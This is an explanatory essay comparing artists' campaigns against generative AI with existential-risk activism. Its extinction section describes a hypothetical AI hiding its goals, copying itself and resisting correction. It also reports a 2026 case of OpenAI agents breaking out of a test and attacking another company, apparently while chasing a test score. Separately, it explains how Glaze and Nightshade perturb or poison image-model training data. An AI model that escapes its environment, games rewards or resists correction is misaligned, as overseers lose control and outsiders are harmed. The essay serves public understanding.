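# Artists who oppose generative AI and activists against existential risk: where they agree and where they part

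## Two movements against AI and what each wants stopped

Since 2022 two movements have campaigned against the companies that build artificial intelligence. Illustrators, musicians, writers and actors object to generative AI, meaning software that produces text, images, music or video after training on large collections of existing work. They object because companies trained it on their work without asking. Existential-risk activists want governments to pause, restrict or ban AI development, mainly because they think it could wipe out humanity or permanently take control of the future out of human hands. The movements oppose some of the same companies, including OpenAI and Google, which sell text and image generators and are also trying to build far more capable systems. However, the two movements ask for different laws.

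### Training on scraped work

Building an image generator starts with scraping, in which a program follows links across the web and copies pictures together with their captions. In the most common method, called diffusion, the training software then adds random noise to a copied picture, and a neural network, essentially a very large set of adjustable numbers, estimates the noise using the caption as a clue. The software adjusts the numbers slightly to improve the next estimate, and repeats this process over millions or billions of pictures. When a customer types a description, the trained network starts from pure noise and removes it step by step until a new picture fits the words. Text generators are trained in a similar way, except that the network estimates the next fragment of a copied text. Connor Leahy, who rebuilt OpenAI's GPT-2 model as a student, described the result in Democracy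 Now!'s *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It’s an Adversary Threatening Humanity* as "grown rather than written".

The finished model consists of numbers and doesn't store pictures, although some models can reproduce certain training images almost exactly. In the United States, AI companies use the absence of stored pictures to support their main defence, fair use, a copyright doctrine that permits some copying without permission. Artists answer that the companies had already copied their work to train the model, and that the product now competes with them for the same commissions. In their view, systems that anyone can use today have already harmed them, whether or not those systems become more capable.

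Artists' groups usually sum up their demands as consent, credit and compensation. These are the basis of *Human Made Human Paid*, a 2026 campaign by the American Federation of Musicians (AFM), which represents 70,000 professional musicians in the US and Canada. In its strictest form, consent means that a company may train on a work only if the owner has opted in beforehand. Credit means naming the people whose work was used in training, and compensation means paying them. The AFM does not consider a record label's permission sufficient, and is suing three labels for licensing recordings to the music generators Suno and Udio without paying the musicians. But the union also says, "We are not here to fight technology or tools for music creation."

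### The argument about extinction

The activists' argument concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time and the next ones in development. The behaviour of such a system comes from billions of numbers set during training, not from code that developers write line by line, and nobody can yet read the system's aims from those numbers. Developers also reward the system for completing tasks, so it may end up pursuing whatever earned the reward instead of what they intended. They can notice and correct this in a weak system, but the activists worry about superintelligence, AI that would outperform humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, including science, business and military strategy. Almost any goal is easier to reach if nobody switches the system off, so a superintelligence with the wrong goal would have reason to hide it, make copies of itself and resist correction.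 Even without malice, it might kill people because it put their resources to another use, or because they were in a position to build a rival. Leahy, now US executive director of the campaign group ControlAI, adds in the interview with Democracy Now! that once AI can do the work of the best AI engineers, a million copies could work day and night on the next generation, and people might have little time to catch a mistake.

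Leahy could also point to a real case from 2026, when AI agents at OpenAI broke out of a test environment and attacked another company. He described a swarm that had plotted its escape for months. METR, an independent evaluator, published an investigation that August and found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how OpenAI scored the test. This is decent evidence for the step about rewards and unintended goals, but weaker evidence for the step from there to a takeover.

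Two documents from 2023 brought the argument to a wide public. In March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. About 30,000 people signed, according to Shaastra's *Pause before you leap* (2026), but the laboratories carried on. In May the Center for AI Safety published its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that ranks the risk of extinction from AI as "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It proposes no policy, which helps explain how the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic could sign it along with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most prominent scientists in the field. Emad Mostaque also signed. He was then head of Stability AI, which artists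 were already suing over its image generator.

Experts disagree widely about how likely extinction is. PauseAI's *FAQ* reports that AI safety researchers put the chance of a very bad outcome anywhere from 2% to 97%, with an average of 30%. Among AI researchers in general, the mean is about 14% and the median 5%, so a minority with high estimates pulls the mean up. PauseAI warns of selection bias in both groups, because people who fear AI tend to go into safety research and people who expect good from it tend to build it. These figures are informed opinions, and nobody can measure the risk directly.

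The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI labs are gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, the company's alignment science lead, replied that Coxon was correct (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) found that 73% of Americans were concerned about AI that month. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* shows that concern among liberals rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% now, while concern among conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. Neither poll isolates the effect of Coxon's resignation.

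### Who demands what

PauseAI is the best-known protest group. Joep Meindertsma founded it in Utrecht in May 2023 and took its name from the open letter of that March (Goldman, 2026, *Pause AI and Stop AI*). The Future of Life Institute is now its largest single funder. The group defines a pause as a halt to the development of more capable frontier AI under an international treaty. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, Matilda da Rui and Maxime Fournes, PauseAI's chief executive, restate the demand as a pause on "advanced general-purpose AI development" and describe it as a means they would give up for a better one.

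PauseAI has changed which models it wants stopped. In October 2024, PauseAI (2024) wanted a halt to training any general model more powerful than GPT-4 unless its developer could guarantee safety. A model counted as more powerful if it had more than 10¹² parameters (the adjustable numbers), if it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train, or if developers could expect it to outperform GPT-4. The number of operations is called training compute, and lawmakers often use it to define frontier AI. Four months later, PauseAI (2025) had replaced the headline demand with a "temporary pause" on the most powerful general systems, without mentioning GPT-4. The change matters for the comparison with artists because companies now sell many models well above GPT-4, so the older threshold would cover tools in daily use, while the newer wording covers whichever systems are most powerful at the time.

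PauseAI would lift the pause once developers know how to build such systems safely and the public has democratic control over them. If the safety problem cannot be solved, PauseAI would never allow the training. PauseAI calls the pause "temporary" in the hope that it will end, but the proposed treaty would not guarantee that.

PauseAI US, a separate organisation under Holly Elmore, asks on its donation page for a pause on frontier AI development "until it is safe to proceed", again by treaty, but it expects most of its effect to come from making milder safety laws politically possible. It has founded more than 50 local groups in 25 states and held 194 meetings with lawmakers. In 2026 the international group publicly withdrew its endorsement of PauseAI US. The passages that readers quote in replies to *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US* concern Elmore's public judgements of AI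 researchers' character. The two organisations still ask for nearly the same policies.

Stop AI wants a permanent ban on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI more capable than any one human across all domains. According to Goldman, Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter founded the group in 2024 after splitting with PauseAI over illegal civil disobedience. Stop AI removed both men in 2025. In February 2025, members chained and locked the front doors of OpenAI's headquarters during a sit-in. One of them, Wynd Kaufmyn, a 69-year-old retired engineering teacher, went to jail in 2026 to serve a two-week sentence for it, Democracy Now! reported.

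Stop AI calls for a ban rather than the pause PauseAI wants, because it believes no experiment could ever show that an AGI will stay safe forever. Its proposal asks governments to destroy existing general-purpose models at or above GPT-4's level, starting with those that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, and then to lower the limit for all neural networks to 10¹². The group believes this would leave room for specialised tools, but that seems to be a mistake. An ordinary laptop performs that many operations in seconds, so the limit, taken literally, would outlaw nearly every useful neural network. The group justifies the figure by comparing it with the speed of IBM's Watson computer, but that speed is in operations per second, while the limit applies to the total used in training. Stop AI also goes further than the American public, which wants to slow AI development but not stop it,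 according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a September 2026 poll.

ControlAI works mainly through legislators and sets its limit at a higher level of capability. It asks governments to prohibit superintelligent AI everywhere, and defines it as AI more powerful than any individual, company or nation. The group is relaxed about everything below that level. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* says, "Many AI systems are benign. Superintelligent AI is not". Leahy compares the ban to the law on nuclear weapons and wants it to be a crime to build a superintelligence. ControlAI says that it has briefed more than 300 lawmakers in four countries and that over 100 in the UK support the campaign.

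### How the demands compare

| | Artists' campaigns | Existential-risk activists |
|---|---|---|
| Harm feared | Companies copy creative work without permission and sell a product that competes with its makers | Humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future |
| When it comes | Now | In the future, perhaps within months, perhaps in decades |
| Systems targeted | Generators of images, text, music and video already on the market, whatever their size | Frontier AI and superintelligence |
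| Remedy | Consent, credit and compensation | A pause (PauseAI, PauseAI US), a permanent ban on AGI (Stop AI) or a ban on superintelligence (ControlAI) |
| What would satisfy them | Permission beforehand, a named credit and payment | For PauseAI, safe methods and democratic control; for Stop AI, a permanent end; for ControlAI, an enforced worldwide prohibition |

Many existential-risk activists accept or even welcome today's AI tools, while many artists object to those tools first. PauseAI describes most of its members as techno-optimists, some of them AI developers, and promises that almost all existing AI would stay legal. Ginnia Cheng interviewed Laiba Rehman, a PauseAI volunteer, for Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future* and calls her "no technophobe". Rehman took up biology hoping to extend human life and came to believe that AI could cause extinction within two years.

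PauseAI's rules for its own volunteers show the same attitude. Its *Communication Strategy* lets them use AI models for research and for working out ideas, but forbids them to publish AI-generated pictures. An illustrator might welcome that rule, but the reason given is that opponents could call the group hypocritical, not that artists' work was scraped. PauseAI's *Core messaging and talking points* advises spokespeople to open with what listeners already see, such as image generation and lost customer service jobs, and then to turn to the far more powerful systems on the way. The demand that follows is not about the present harms.

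A small image generator trained on scraped illustrations would break the opt-in rule that artists want, but it would fall far below any limit that PauseAI or ControlAI proposes. If a developer licensed and paid for every work used to train a frontier model, the model could meet all of the AFM's terms, and PauseAI would still want its training halted.

The two movements' demands overlap in places. In 2024, PauseAI listed a ban on training with copyrighted material among its secondary measures, partly to help with copyright problems and partly to slow progress towards superintelligence. An opt-in rule with cheap licences would help with copyright but might do little to slow that progress. Stop AI, which was also founded to prevent extinction, goes much further than PauseAI. It wants governments to ban all AI-generated images, video, audio and text and to destroy what already exists, and its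 reasons include the theft of work from writers, actors and artists. It would also let the members of a profession vote to keep an AI tool out of their field. These demands go well beyond what the musicians' union asks for its own members.

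## The artists' case and how they have pursued it

Karla Ortiz, a San Francisco concept artist who has worked on *Black Panther* and other Marvel films, put the artists' case to a US Senate subcommittee in *Written Testimony of Karla Ortiz* (2023). In April 2022 she had come across a website of AI images presented as "studies" of named artists. Some of the artists were her friends, and none of them had heard of the site. Later that year she found almost all of her fine art in LAION, a dataset of links to about five billion captioned pictures, which Stability AI and others used to train image generators.

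The generators also let customers include an artist's name in a prompt. Ortiz testified that by December 2022, users of three generators had done this with the name of the Polish illustrator Greg Rutkowski about 400,000 times. The companies charged for such pictures, and Rutkowski got nothing. Ortiz called generative AI an "existential threat to our careers", by which she meant the loss of work, not human extinction.

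### Consent and jobs

Campaigners usually make two arguments together. The consent argument is about how a company got its training data, and it would hold even if no one lost a commission to the generator. The labour argument is about what the product does to people's work, so paying for every picture would not answer it.

Ortiz wants an opt-in rule for consent. Under an opt-out rule, she argued, artists would have to check every new model and every copy of their work that somebody else had uploaded. They might also be too late, because developers can't reliably remove a picture's influence from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. Defenders of the companies often reply that human artists learn from other people's pictures too. Ortiz calls this a false equivalence, since painters also draw on their own lives and technical knowledge, and few can imitate a colleague well enough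 to fool a buyer. The difference in scale is probably a better answer, although it relies partly on the labour argument. A student who learns to paint like Rutkowski adds one competitor, while a generator offers his style to every customer at once.

Ortiz set out the labour argument more fully in her written answers to a senator, *Questions from Senator Tillis for Karla Ortiz* (2023). A client describes a picture, the artist sends sketches, they adjust them together, and the artist paints the final version. In her view, a generator replaces the artist at every step. She is paid by the hour, and generative AI had reduced her duties on three productions. She had also heard of veteran artists being asked to correct errors in AI images for less money, and could imagine one director making those corrections on a production that would once have employed dozens of artists.

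These are anecdotes, and Ortiz acknowledged that no official studies existed. *Glaze* (Shan, Cryan and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 1,207 people, nearly all of them full-time or part-time artists. Among the artists, 97% expected AI imitation to reduce job security for some in the profession, and 24% thought AI had already affected their own. Artists passed the survey around their professional groups, so people worried about AI may have been more likely to answer.

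Some of these artists seemed to think that full licensing would answer the labour argument. Shan and colleagues were surprised that most participants objected to the scraping and not just to the existence of AI art. One wrote that with permission and payment, "I would have no problem."

However, licensing would probably do little to protect jobs. If a company paid $1 billion for the five billion pictures in LAION, or 20 cents a picture, an illustrator with 500 pictures in the dataset would receive $100 and then compete with the generator for years. A royalty on each generated image might pay better, but the company would have to divide it among a huge number of people. Licence fees would make generators more expensive to train, but a flat fee would not change the cost of producing one more picture, which is close to nothing.

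The right to refuse would not protect jobs either unless very many artists used it together, because a company can train on the work of those who agree. Often it doesn't need the artist's agreement. Film studios usually own the designs they commission, so a studio could license a concept artist's drawings to train the system that replaces her. Adobe trained its Firefly generator partly on its own library of stock pictures, and according to Ortiz the contributors had no chance to opt in or out. The musicians' union's lawsuit against three record labels concerns the same problem.

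Some of Ortiz's proposals go beyond licensing. She asked for an immediate tax on companies that replace jobs with generative AI, regardless of how they obtained their training data. She also wrote that she would prefer her work never to be used for training, a preference no licence fee would satisfy.

Copyright law is better suited to the consent argument. The digital rights group EFF (2026) told a court in a case about language models that copyright exists to inhibit infringement, "not creative competition". On the other side, Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents copyright owners, argued in the litigation against OpenAI that a healthy market in training licences already exists and that courts can count harm to that market against fair use, though losing a licence fee is a much smaller harm than losing a career.

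In June 2025, two federal judges held in lawsuits brought by book authors that the AI training at issue was fair use, but they took different views of competition from AI-written works. William Alsup, ruling on Anthropic, compared the authors' complaint to objecting that schoolchildren who learn to write well will produce competing books. Vince Chhabria, ruling on Meta, thought a flood of AI-written works could defeat a fair use defence, but found that the authors had not proved it. *ARTificial*, an essay in the Yale Law Journal, warns that stretching copyright to fit generative AI could hold back innovation and still fail to give creators consent, attribution and compensation.

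### Andersen v. Stability AI

Ortiz had already filed a lawsuit when she testified. In January 2023 she, the cartoonist Sarah Andersen and the artist Kelly McKernan brought the first copyright class action against companies that make image generators: Stability AI, Midjourney and DeviantArt, an art-sharing site with its own generator. In a class action, a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position, a group the artists now estimate to be in the millions.

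In October 2023 Judge William Orrick dismissed most of the artists' complaint, finding it "defective in many respects", as Center for Art Law's *Artificial Intelligence and Artists' Intellectual Property* (2024) recounts. He allowed only one claim to proceed, that Stability AI had infringed copyright by copying scraped pictures for training. The artists had also alleged that Stability's generator, Stable Diffusion, contains "compressed copies" of their work, and Orrick told them to define the phrase and supply facts. That November they filed an amended complaint with seven more artists and a fourth defendant, Runway AI, which they accused of helping to train Stable Diffusion.

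Orrick let all the copyright claims proceed in August 2024. His order, the Northern District of California's *Andersen v. Stability AI Ltd* (2024), covers three ways a company might have infringed: copying pictures to train the model, possessing a model that itself contains copies, and distributing that model. The second could matter most, because if the model is itself a copy, the product and each download of it are unlawful. If only the training copies infringe, a company might destroy them and keep selling the finished model.

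The artists supported this theory with research in which generators reproduced training images. They also quoted Stability's chief executive, who had described compressing 100,000 gigabytes of images into a two-gigabyte file that can "recreate" them. Orrick wrote that storing works as "algorithmic or mathematical representations" was no obstacle to the claim at this stage. But a judge deciding whether to dismiss a case has to assume that the allegations are true, so Orrick ruled only that the artists may try to prove them. Matthew Butterick, one of their lawyers, acknowledged in *The end of the beginning* that the ruling "only means we get to start."

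Orrick also permanently dismissed claims that the companies had stripped signatures and other copyright information from the artists' pictures, because the artists had not alleged that any output was identical to a plaintiff's work.

The model theory has a weakness. If the two-gigabyte file drew on all five billion pictures in LAION, it would have less than half a byte for each, far too little to hold a usable copy of every one. But an academic study that Ortiz cited estimated that 1.88% of generated images closely reproduced a training picture.

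In January 2024, the film concept artist Reid Southen and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published *Generative AI Has a Visual Plagiarism Problem*, which included images from Midjourney and OpenAI's DALL-E 3 that appeared to show copyrighted characters. Open Future's *Copyright has a discovery problem* (2024) noted that even quite generic prompts could return something very close to a frame from a popular film. According to Marcus, Midjourney reacted by revoking Southen's access and deleting his history.

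This is strong evidence that generators can reproduce training pictures, but it probably helps film studios more than illustrators. Models tend to memorise pictures that appear many times in the training data, such as stills from famous films, and most of an illustrator's portfolio does not appear that often. Disney and Warner Bros. both sued Midjourney in 2025.

By January 2026 the case had eight plaintiffs, according to the parties' *Joint Case Management Statement* (2026): Andersen, Ortiz, Rutkowski, Gregory Manchess, Gerald Brom, Jingna Zhang, Julia Kaye and Adam Ellis. The filing no longer lists McKernan or Hawke Southworth, who had joined in 2023. The artists want damages and the destruction of all infringing copies. They also asked to amend their complaint again to add evidence, found in the companies' documents, of further copying by Midjourney and DeviantArt.

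They have since asked for more time twice, partly because they had trouble finding a qualified machine learning expert willing to testify. In February 2026 Orrick moved the summary judgment hearing, where he could decide fair use without a trial, from November 2026 to 17 February 2027, the legal blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World reported. On 28 September he moved it again, to 29 September 2027, and wrote that he did not expect to allow further delays (PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026)). The first lawsuit of its kind will have run for more than four and a half years before he hears argument on its central question, and he has not set a trial date.

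Copyright protects particular works and not a style, so even a complete win on copyright would not address one of the artists' main grievances, the imitation of their styles. Some of the plaintiffs are trying trademark law for that. Midjourney's chief executive posted a list of 4,700 artists to advertise the styles the product could produce, and these plaintiffs say the list misled customers into thinking the artists endorsed the product. Orrick has allowed that claim to go ahead too.

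### Glaze and Nightshade

Computer scientists at the University of Chicago worked with Ortiz and other artists to look for a technical way to protect an artist's style. Their first tool, Glaze, is a program that artists run on a picture before posting it online. It is meant to stop people from copying an artist's style by fine-tuning a generator (training an existing model a little further) on pictures they have downloaded. In 2023, fine-tuning took as few as 20 pictures and less than 20 minutes on a cheap graphics card.

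A generator first converts each training picture into a list of numbers, called features, that represent its content and style. Two pictures can look almost the same to a person and still have quite different features. Glaze exploits this in four steps:

1. It picks a target style that differs clearly from the artist's own, such as Van Gogh's for an artist who paints realistic portraits.
2. It uses an existing AI model to repaint the picture in the target style, with the same subject and layout. Nobody posts this version, which serves only as a guide.
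3. It searches for small changes to the original picture that move its features towards those of the repainted version, and keeps the changes too faint to bother a viewer.
4. The artist posts the altered picture. A model fine-tuned on enough of these learns to connect the artist's name with the wrong style.

The third step is an optimisation problem:

choose δ to minimise Dist(Φ(x + δ), Φ(Ω(x, T))), subject to |δ| < p

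Here x is the original picture and δ is the change that Glaze makes to it. Ω(x, T) is the picture repainted in target style T, Φ converts a picture into features, and Dist is the distance between two sets of features. The size of the visible change, |δ|, must stay below a limit p. Since the original and the repainted version show the same subject, almost all of the change alters the style.

Shan and colleagues tested Glaze on Stable Diffusion 2.1, a model from late 2022, with unpublished pictures from four working artists. They asked other artists whether the tool had prevented the imitation. These artists judged the style safe in fewer than 5% of ratings without Glaze and in about 94% with it. When the artist had treated only a quarter of the pictures, the figure was still 87%. It stayed above 85% when the imitator used the countermeasures the team had thought of. These are good results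 for 2023, but they don't show how Glaze performs against today's generators.

Nightshade, from the same laboratory, is more aggressive. It is designed to corrupt what a model learns about a whole concept, such as "dog". The tool takes a correctly captioned picture of a dog and changes it slightly so that its features match those of a cat. A person still sees a dog, so the picture looks like good training data. A model trained on enough of these pictures starts to produce cats when asked for dogs. Few are needed because even a dataset of billions of pictures contains relatively few of any one thing. In the team's tests, fewer than 100 altered pictures could corrupt a concept in SDXL, then a new model from Stability AI.

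The tool's purpose is partly economic. *Nightshade* (2023) expresses the hope that such tools will encourage companies and owners to negotiate "licensed procurement of training data". If scraped pictures might damage a model, companies may find it cheaper to license clean ones. Nightshade gives artists some leverage to insist on consent, but it would not affect a generator trained only on licensed pictures.

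In 2024, however, a team from ETH Zurich and Google DeepMind found that imitators could defeat Glaze and similar tools with simple methods, such as enlarging the picture with ordinary software before training. LightShed, a neural network that another group of academics presented in 2025, learns to recognise and remove the changes made by tools like Nightshade. The developers can improve their tools, but this doesn't protect pictures that have already been downloaded, which an imitator can keep until a better removal method appears. Glaze and Nightshade can still make careless scraping more costly, but they are weak protection against anyone determined. Many artists may use them anyway, because the alternative is to stop showing work online, where most of them find their customers.

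### What the campaigns ask for

Licensing would meet the demands of some public campaigns more fully than others. In May 2023 the artist and writer Molly Crabapple and the Center for Artistic Inquiry and Reporting published an open letter asking publishers and newsrooms not to use AI-generated images. The letter called the training of generators "the greatest art heist in history", but its request does more to protect illustrators' jobs than to address the alleged theft. A magazine that complies has to hire an illustrator even if a fully licensed generator is available. The campaign's weakness is that it depends on publishers complying voluntarily.

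Ed Newton-Rex, a composer, has campaigned for AI companies to license their training data. He ran the audio team at Stability AI and resigned in November 2023 because the company maintained that training on copyrighted work was fair use. His team had trained its music generator on licensed recordings, so he knew first-hand that a company could build one that way. In January 2024 he launched Fairly Trained, a non-profit that certifies generative AI companies if they have permission for their training data. Certification helps customers who care about consent, but musicians can still lose work to a certified music generator.

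Newton-Rex also organised the *Statement on AI Training* in October 2024. Its single sentence calls the unlicensed use of creative works for training "a major, unjust threat to the livelihoods" of their makers and says it "must not be permitted". More than 50,000 people have signed, partly because the statement names lost livelihoods as the harm but asks only for an end to unlicensed training. People who would welcome a licensed generator can therefore sign alongside people who would refuse any.

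The campaigns of 2026 mostly take the same position. Stealing Isn't Innovation accuses technology companies of theft and recommends licensing deals instead. The Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative-industry groups, launched it in January with the support of hundreds of artists, including Scarlett Johansson and Cate Blanchett. Illustrators in the UK have their own campaign, We Are Better Than This. The musicians' Human Made Human Paid campaign also accepts the technology, on the union's terms.

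Butterick quotes Brian Merchant, a historian of the Luddites, who has a broader idea of consent. Merchant describes the Andersen case and the organising of the Animation Guild, a Hollywood union, as attempts to win consent over "how the technology is used in their lives". Consent in this sense covers the workplace as well as the training data, and unions can bargain for it without any change in copyright law. In 2023, after a strike of almost five months, the Writers Guild of America won a contract that bars studios from making writers use AI or from using AI-written text to reduce writers' credit. Most illustrators can't bargain this way because they are usually freelancers, and US antitrust law generally prevents freelancers from bargaining together over rates. They therefore depend more on the courts, new laws and the goodwill of publishers.

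## The arguments for and against an alliance

Most illustrators can't bargain as a group, so they need political allies, and existential-risk activists have volunteers, donors and contacts in legislatures. But the artists' best-known arguments don't depend on whether superintelligence is dangerous. Ortiz's Senate testimony was about scraping and lost work, and Southen's article with Marcus was about generators that reproduce frames from films.

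Newton-Rex has had some contact with the existential-risk movement. According to King's College London, he founded Jukedeck, one of the first AI music startups, in 2010. In his TED talk, *How AI Models Steal Creative Work*, Newton-Rex (2024) called the technology and vision behind generative AI "amazing" and objected only to how companies get their data. He said they may spend a million dollars on an engineer and a billion on a model, but expect the training data for free. In June 2025 he was a guest on the podcast of the Future of Life Institute, which had published the pause letter. The episode, *Will AI Companies Respect Creators’ Rights?* (2025), is mostly about music and copyright, with shorter parts on the longer-term future of AI and on living standards. An existential-risk organisation therefore gave a copyright campaigner about an hour and a half, though his appearance doesn't tell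 us what he thinks about extinction.

Others in the art world distrust the whole subject of existential risk. Dejan Grba, an artist and scholar in Belgrade who is not a campaigner, includes existential-risk studies in a critique of speculation about AI in *Insidious Imaginaries* (2025). In his view, the field's bold predictions owe a lot to vague theory and to the temptation to exploit the economic and political turmoil around AI.

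### The charge of distraction

Critics often accuse existential-risk activists of helping AI companies by drawing attention away from harms that have already happened. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender, two critics of the industry, wrote in Scientific American in 2023 that corporate labs misdirect regulators towards "imaginary scenarios". Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, called that year's statement on the risk of extinction from AI "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm" in Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*.

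A company might benefit from warning that its next model could end the world. In doing so, it also tells investors that the model will be extremely powerful, and it can ask lawmakers to judge it on a future danger while it defends its past scraping in court. The 2023 statement, which proposed no policy, suited these purposes well.

A demand to ban the product is much less flattering to the industry. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that by April 2026, super PACs (political committees that can raise unlimited money) backed by Meta and OpenAI were attacking the AI safety community as "doomers" who impede American progress. These attacks are hard to reconcile with the idea that talk of extinction serves the whole industry, though it might still serve one company. The super PACs claim that the doomers' rules would favour Anthropic, which took early investment from the safety movement's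 most influential donors. One of these donors, Jaan Tallinn, also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, PauseAI's largest single funder. An artist could reasonably ask about those connections, although the institute also wants to prohibit superintelligence, which would hardly help Anthropic.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments, run in 2024, that tested whether warnings about extinction make people care less about present harms. Of the 10,800 participants, 1,500 were in the UK and the rest were in the United States. Three groups each read five news headlines and opening lines on one topic, either AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing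 would not affect the results. Participants then rated AI's potential to cause various harms.

In the first experiment, the extinction headlines raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale, and their rating for immediate harms by 0.18 points. The main sign of distraction came in the second experiment, where people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After a correction for the large number of comparisons, this difference narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.051). In the third and largest experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily be chance. Participants in that experiment considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they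 had read.

*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, an essay sympathetic to existential-risk concerns, goes too far in concluding that the distraction claim "simply is not true". The experiments measured opinions just after people had read a few headlines, but an artist may be more worried about a legislator who has time for only one AI bill this year. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a September 2026 review, treats the effects on political agendas, funding and regulators' attention as open questions.

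Some evidence comes from politics too. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction argument into steps: talk of extinction makes politicians focus on the future, and that focus reduces what they do about the present. The second step fails if concern about one danger of AI makes people more alert to others, and the paper finds that attention to current harms has held steady or grown. In California, for instance, Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 followed months of news about extinction but still covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs.

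Other evidence is less reassuring for artists. At the UK's AI summit in November 2023, three of the four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to extinction. Google searches are also a small reason for concern. In 2022 and 2023, after adjusting for general interest in AI, a rise of one standard deviation in searches about existential risk went with a fall of about 0.3 in searches about copyright. But something else may explain the link, and searches about copyright grew overall. Copyright disputes also go mainly through the courts, where attention matters less. The delays in *Andersen v. Stability AI* have had ordinary legal causes, such as the search for an expert witness.

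### Barnett's warning to his own side

Some people who worry about extinction also have doubts about an alliance. Matthew Barnett made the best-known case against it in December 2022, in *Slightly against aligning with neo-luddites*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. That month, digital artists had staged a mass protest against AI art on the portfolio site ArtStation, and some reportedly planned to hire a lobbyist. A few of Barnett's friends wanted to join forces with them to slow AI down.

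Barnett sympathised with artists who would lose their income, but he thought nearly free, personalised entertainment would be too valuable to give up for their sake. He did not object to people saying that they also wanted to delay AI, for a different reason, but he worried that they might back the artists' specific policies as "better than nothing".

Barnett listed the main inputs to AI as computing power, data and better algorithms. He argued that if a law restricts only one of these, companies can still make progress with the others, so the law may change what kind of AI they build more than when they build it. He wanted rules that favour the kinds that are easier to control. Artists want rules that protect artists, and he thought such rules would slow the dangerous parts of AI development only by coincidence.

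Badly aimed rules might also last. If Congress rewrote copyright law and later found that a limit on computing power would have worked much better, switching could be very difficult. Lifting the restrictions could be dangerous too, because companies might then advance very suddenly.

Finally, Barnett thought data limits could harm alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend. If companies could train only on public-domain works, talking to a model might feel like talking to a person from more than 95 years ago, and researchers might lose access to data they needed. A commenter who agreed added that language models learn human values mainly by imitating what people write, so a law that greatly reduced the number of writers in the training data would leave out many people's values.

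Barnett allowed one exception, for the case where very powerful AI was less than five years away. Helping vaguely friendly groups to pass poorly designed rules would then be "desperate, but sensible". The exception matters more now than it did in 2022. Rehman, the PauseAI volunteer with a two-year horizon, could accept Barnett's whole argument and still want the alliance.

### The replies

Several readers thought Barnett was arguing against a demand that few artists had made. One said that visual artists mostly wanted opt-in consent or payment, as in the music business, not a ban on copyrighted training data. This commenter compared Stable Diffusion with Dance Diffusion, a music generator made under tighter data limits, and asked whether anyone thought the music generator was less aligned. The commenter thought writers might object to the use of their artistic works, as book authors have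 since done in court, but had heard no calls to stop scraping other text. Under an opt-in rule companies could also license recent books, so a model with no knowledge of the past 95 years seems unlikely.

Other replies compared a data limit's effects on alignment research and on the development of more capable models. A limit makes training harder for everyone, so what matters is which of the two it hinders more. One commenter thought it would clearly and directly slow progress in capabilities, while the damage to alignment was speculative. Another noted that the most useful data for alignment, such as people's feedback on a model's answers, is mostly private. The artists' proposals would probably not stop a company from collecting that feedback from its own users. The critics seem to be right on this point.

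However, one commenter explained how a limit that slows everyone could still backfire. The explanation compares three amounts of computing power and data:

- the smallest amount would produce a dangerous AI if developers already knew all the right algorithms;
- a larger amount would produce a safe AI, because safeguards use extra resources;
- the largest amount would produce a dangerous AI by brute force, with methods like today's.

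The best limit would be between the second and third amounts, where safe AI is possible but brute force is not. A limit below all three would buy time. But if governments then raised it gradually, developers would reach a range where they could build a dangerous AI but not yet a safe one. The commenter was unsure of the order of the last two amounts, and nobody has measured any of the three. The argument is therefore more a reason to be careful about how a limit ends than a reason not to have one.

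Another reply was that people worried about extinction can't choose which laws governments pass, and at best will have a say alongside groups that want other things. The same commenter suspected that anyone who has lost a livelihood to AI would find it easier to see AI as a wider threat. Barnett conceded he had been vague. He still opposed funding the artists' lobbying group, but said he wasn't asking anyone to refuse to work with artists.

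### Lawsuits, lobbyists and public support

Some activists have since proposed paying for artists' lawsuits. Lawsuits rely on existing laws, whereas companies can lobby to weaken a new law before it passes. Supporters compare artists to residents who fight a coal plant because it would ruin their view. They argue that an environmentalist should help the residents, since every delay and legal bill makes the plant less likely to be built. But if the company moves the plant, the residents are satisfied and the plant still burns as much coal. Licensing could likewise satisfy many artists and let AI training continue.

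Opponents of the lawsuits warn that suing could alienate AI company employees who care about safety, and that losing one case makes the next harder to win. The fair use rulings of June 2025 lend some support to the second warning.

Others object to helping the copyright industry in particular. Hardly anyone thinks an image generator could cause extinction, and large copyright owners are already making deals with AI companies. Independent research groups such as EleutherAI depend on open datasets. A strict copyright law could cut off their access to these datasets, while the biggest companies could pay for it. This is a good argument against an alliance with film studios and record labels, but a weaker one against an alliance with artists, who sometimes have to fight those same businesses, as the musicians' union is doing.

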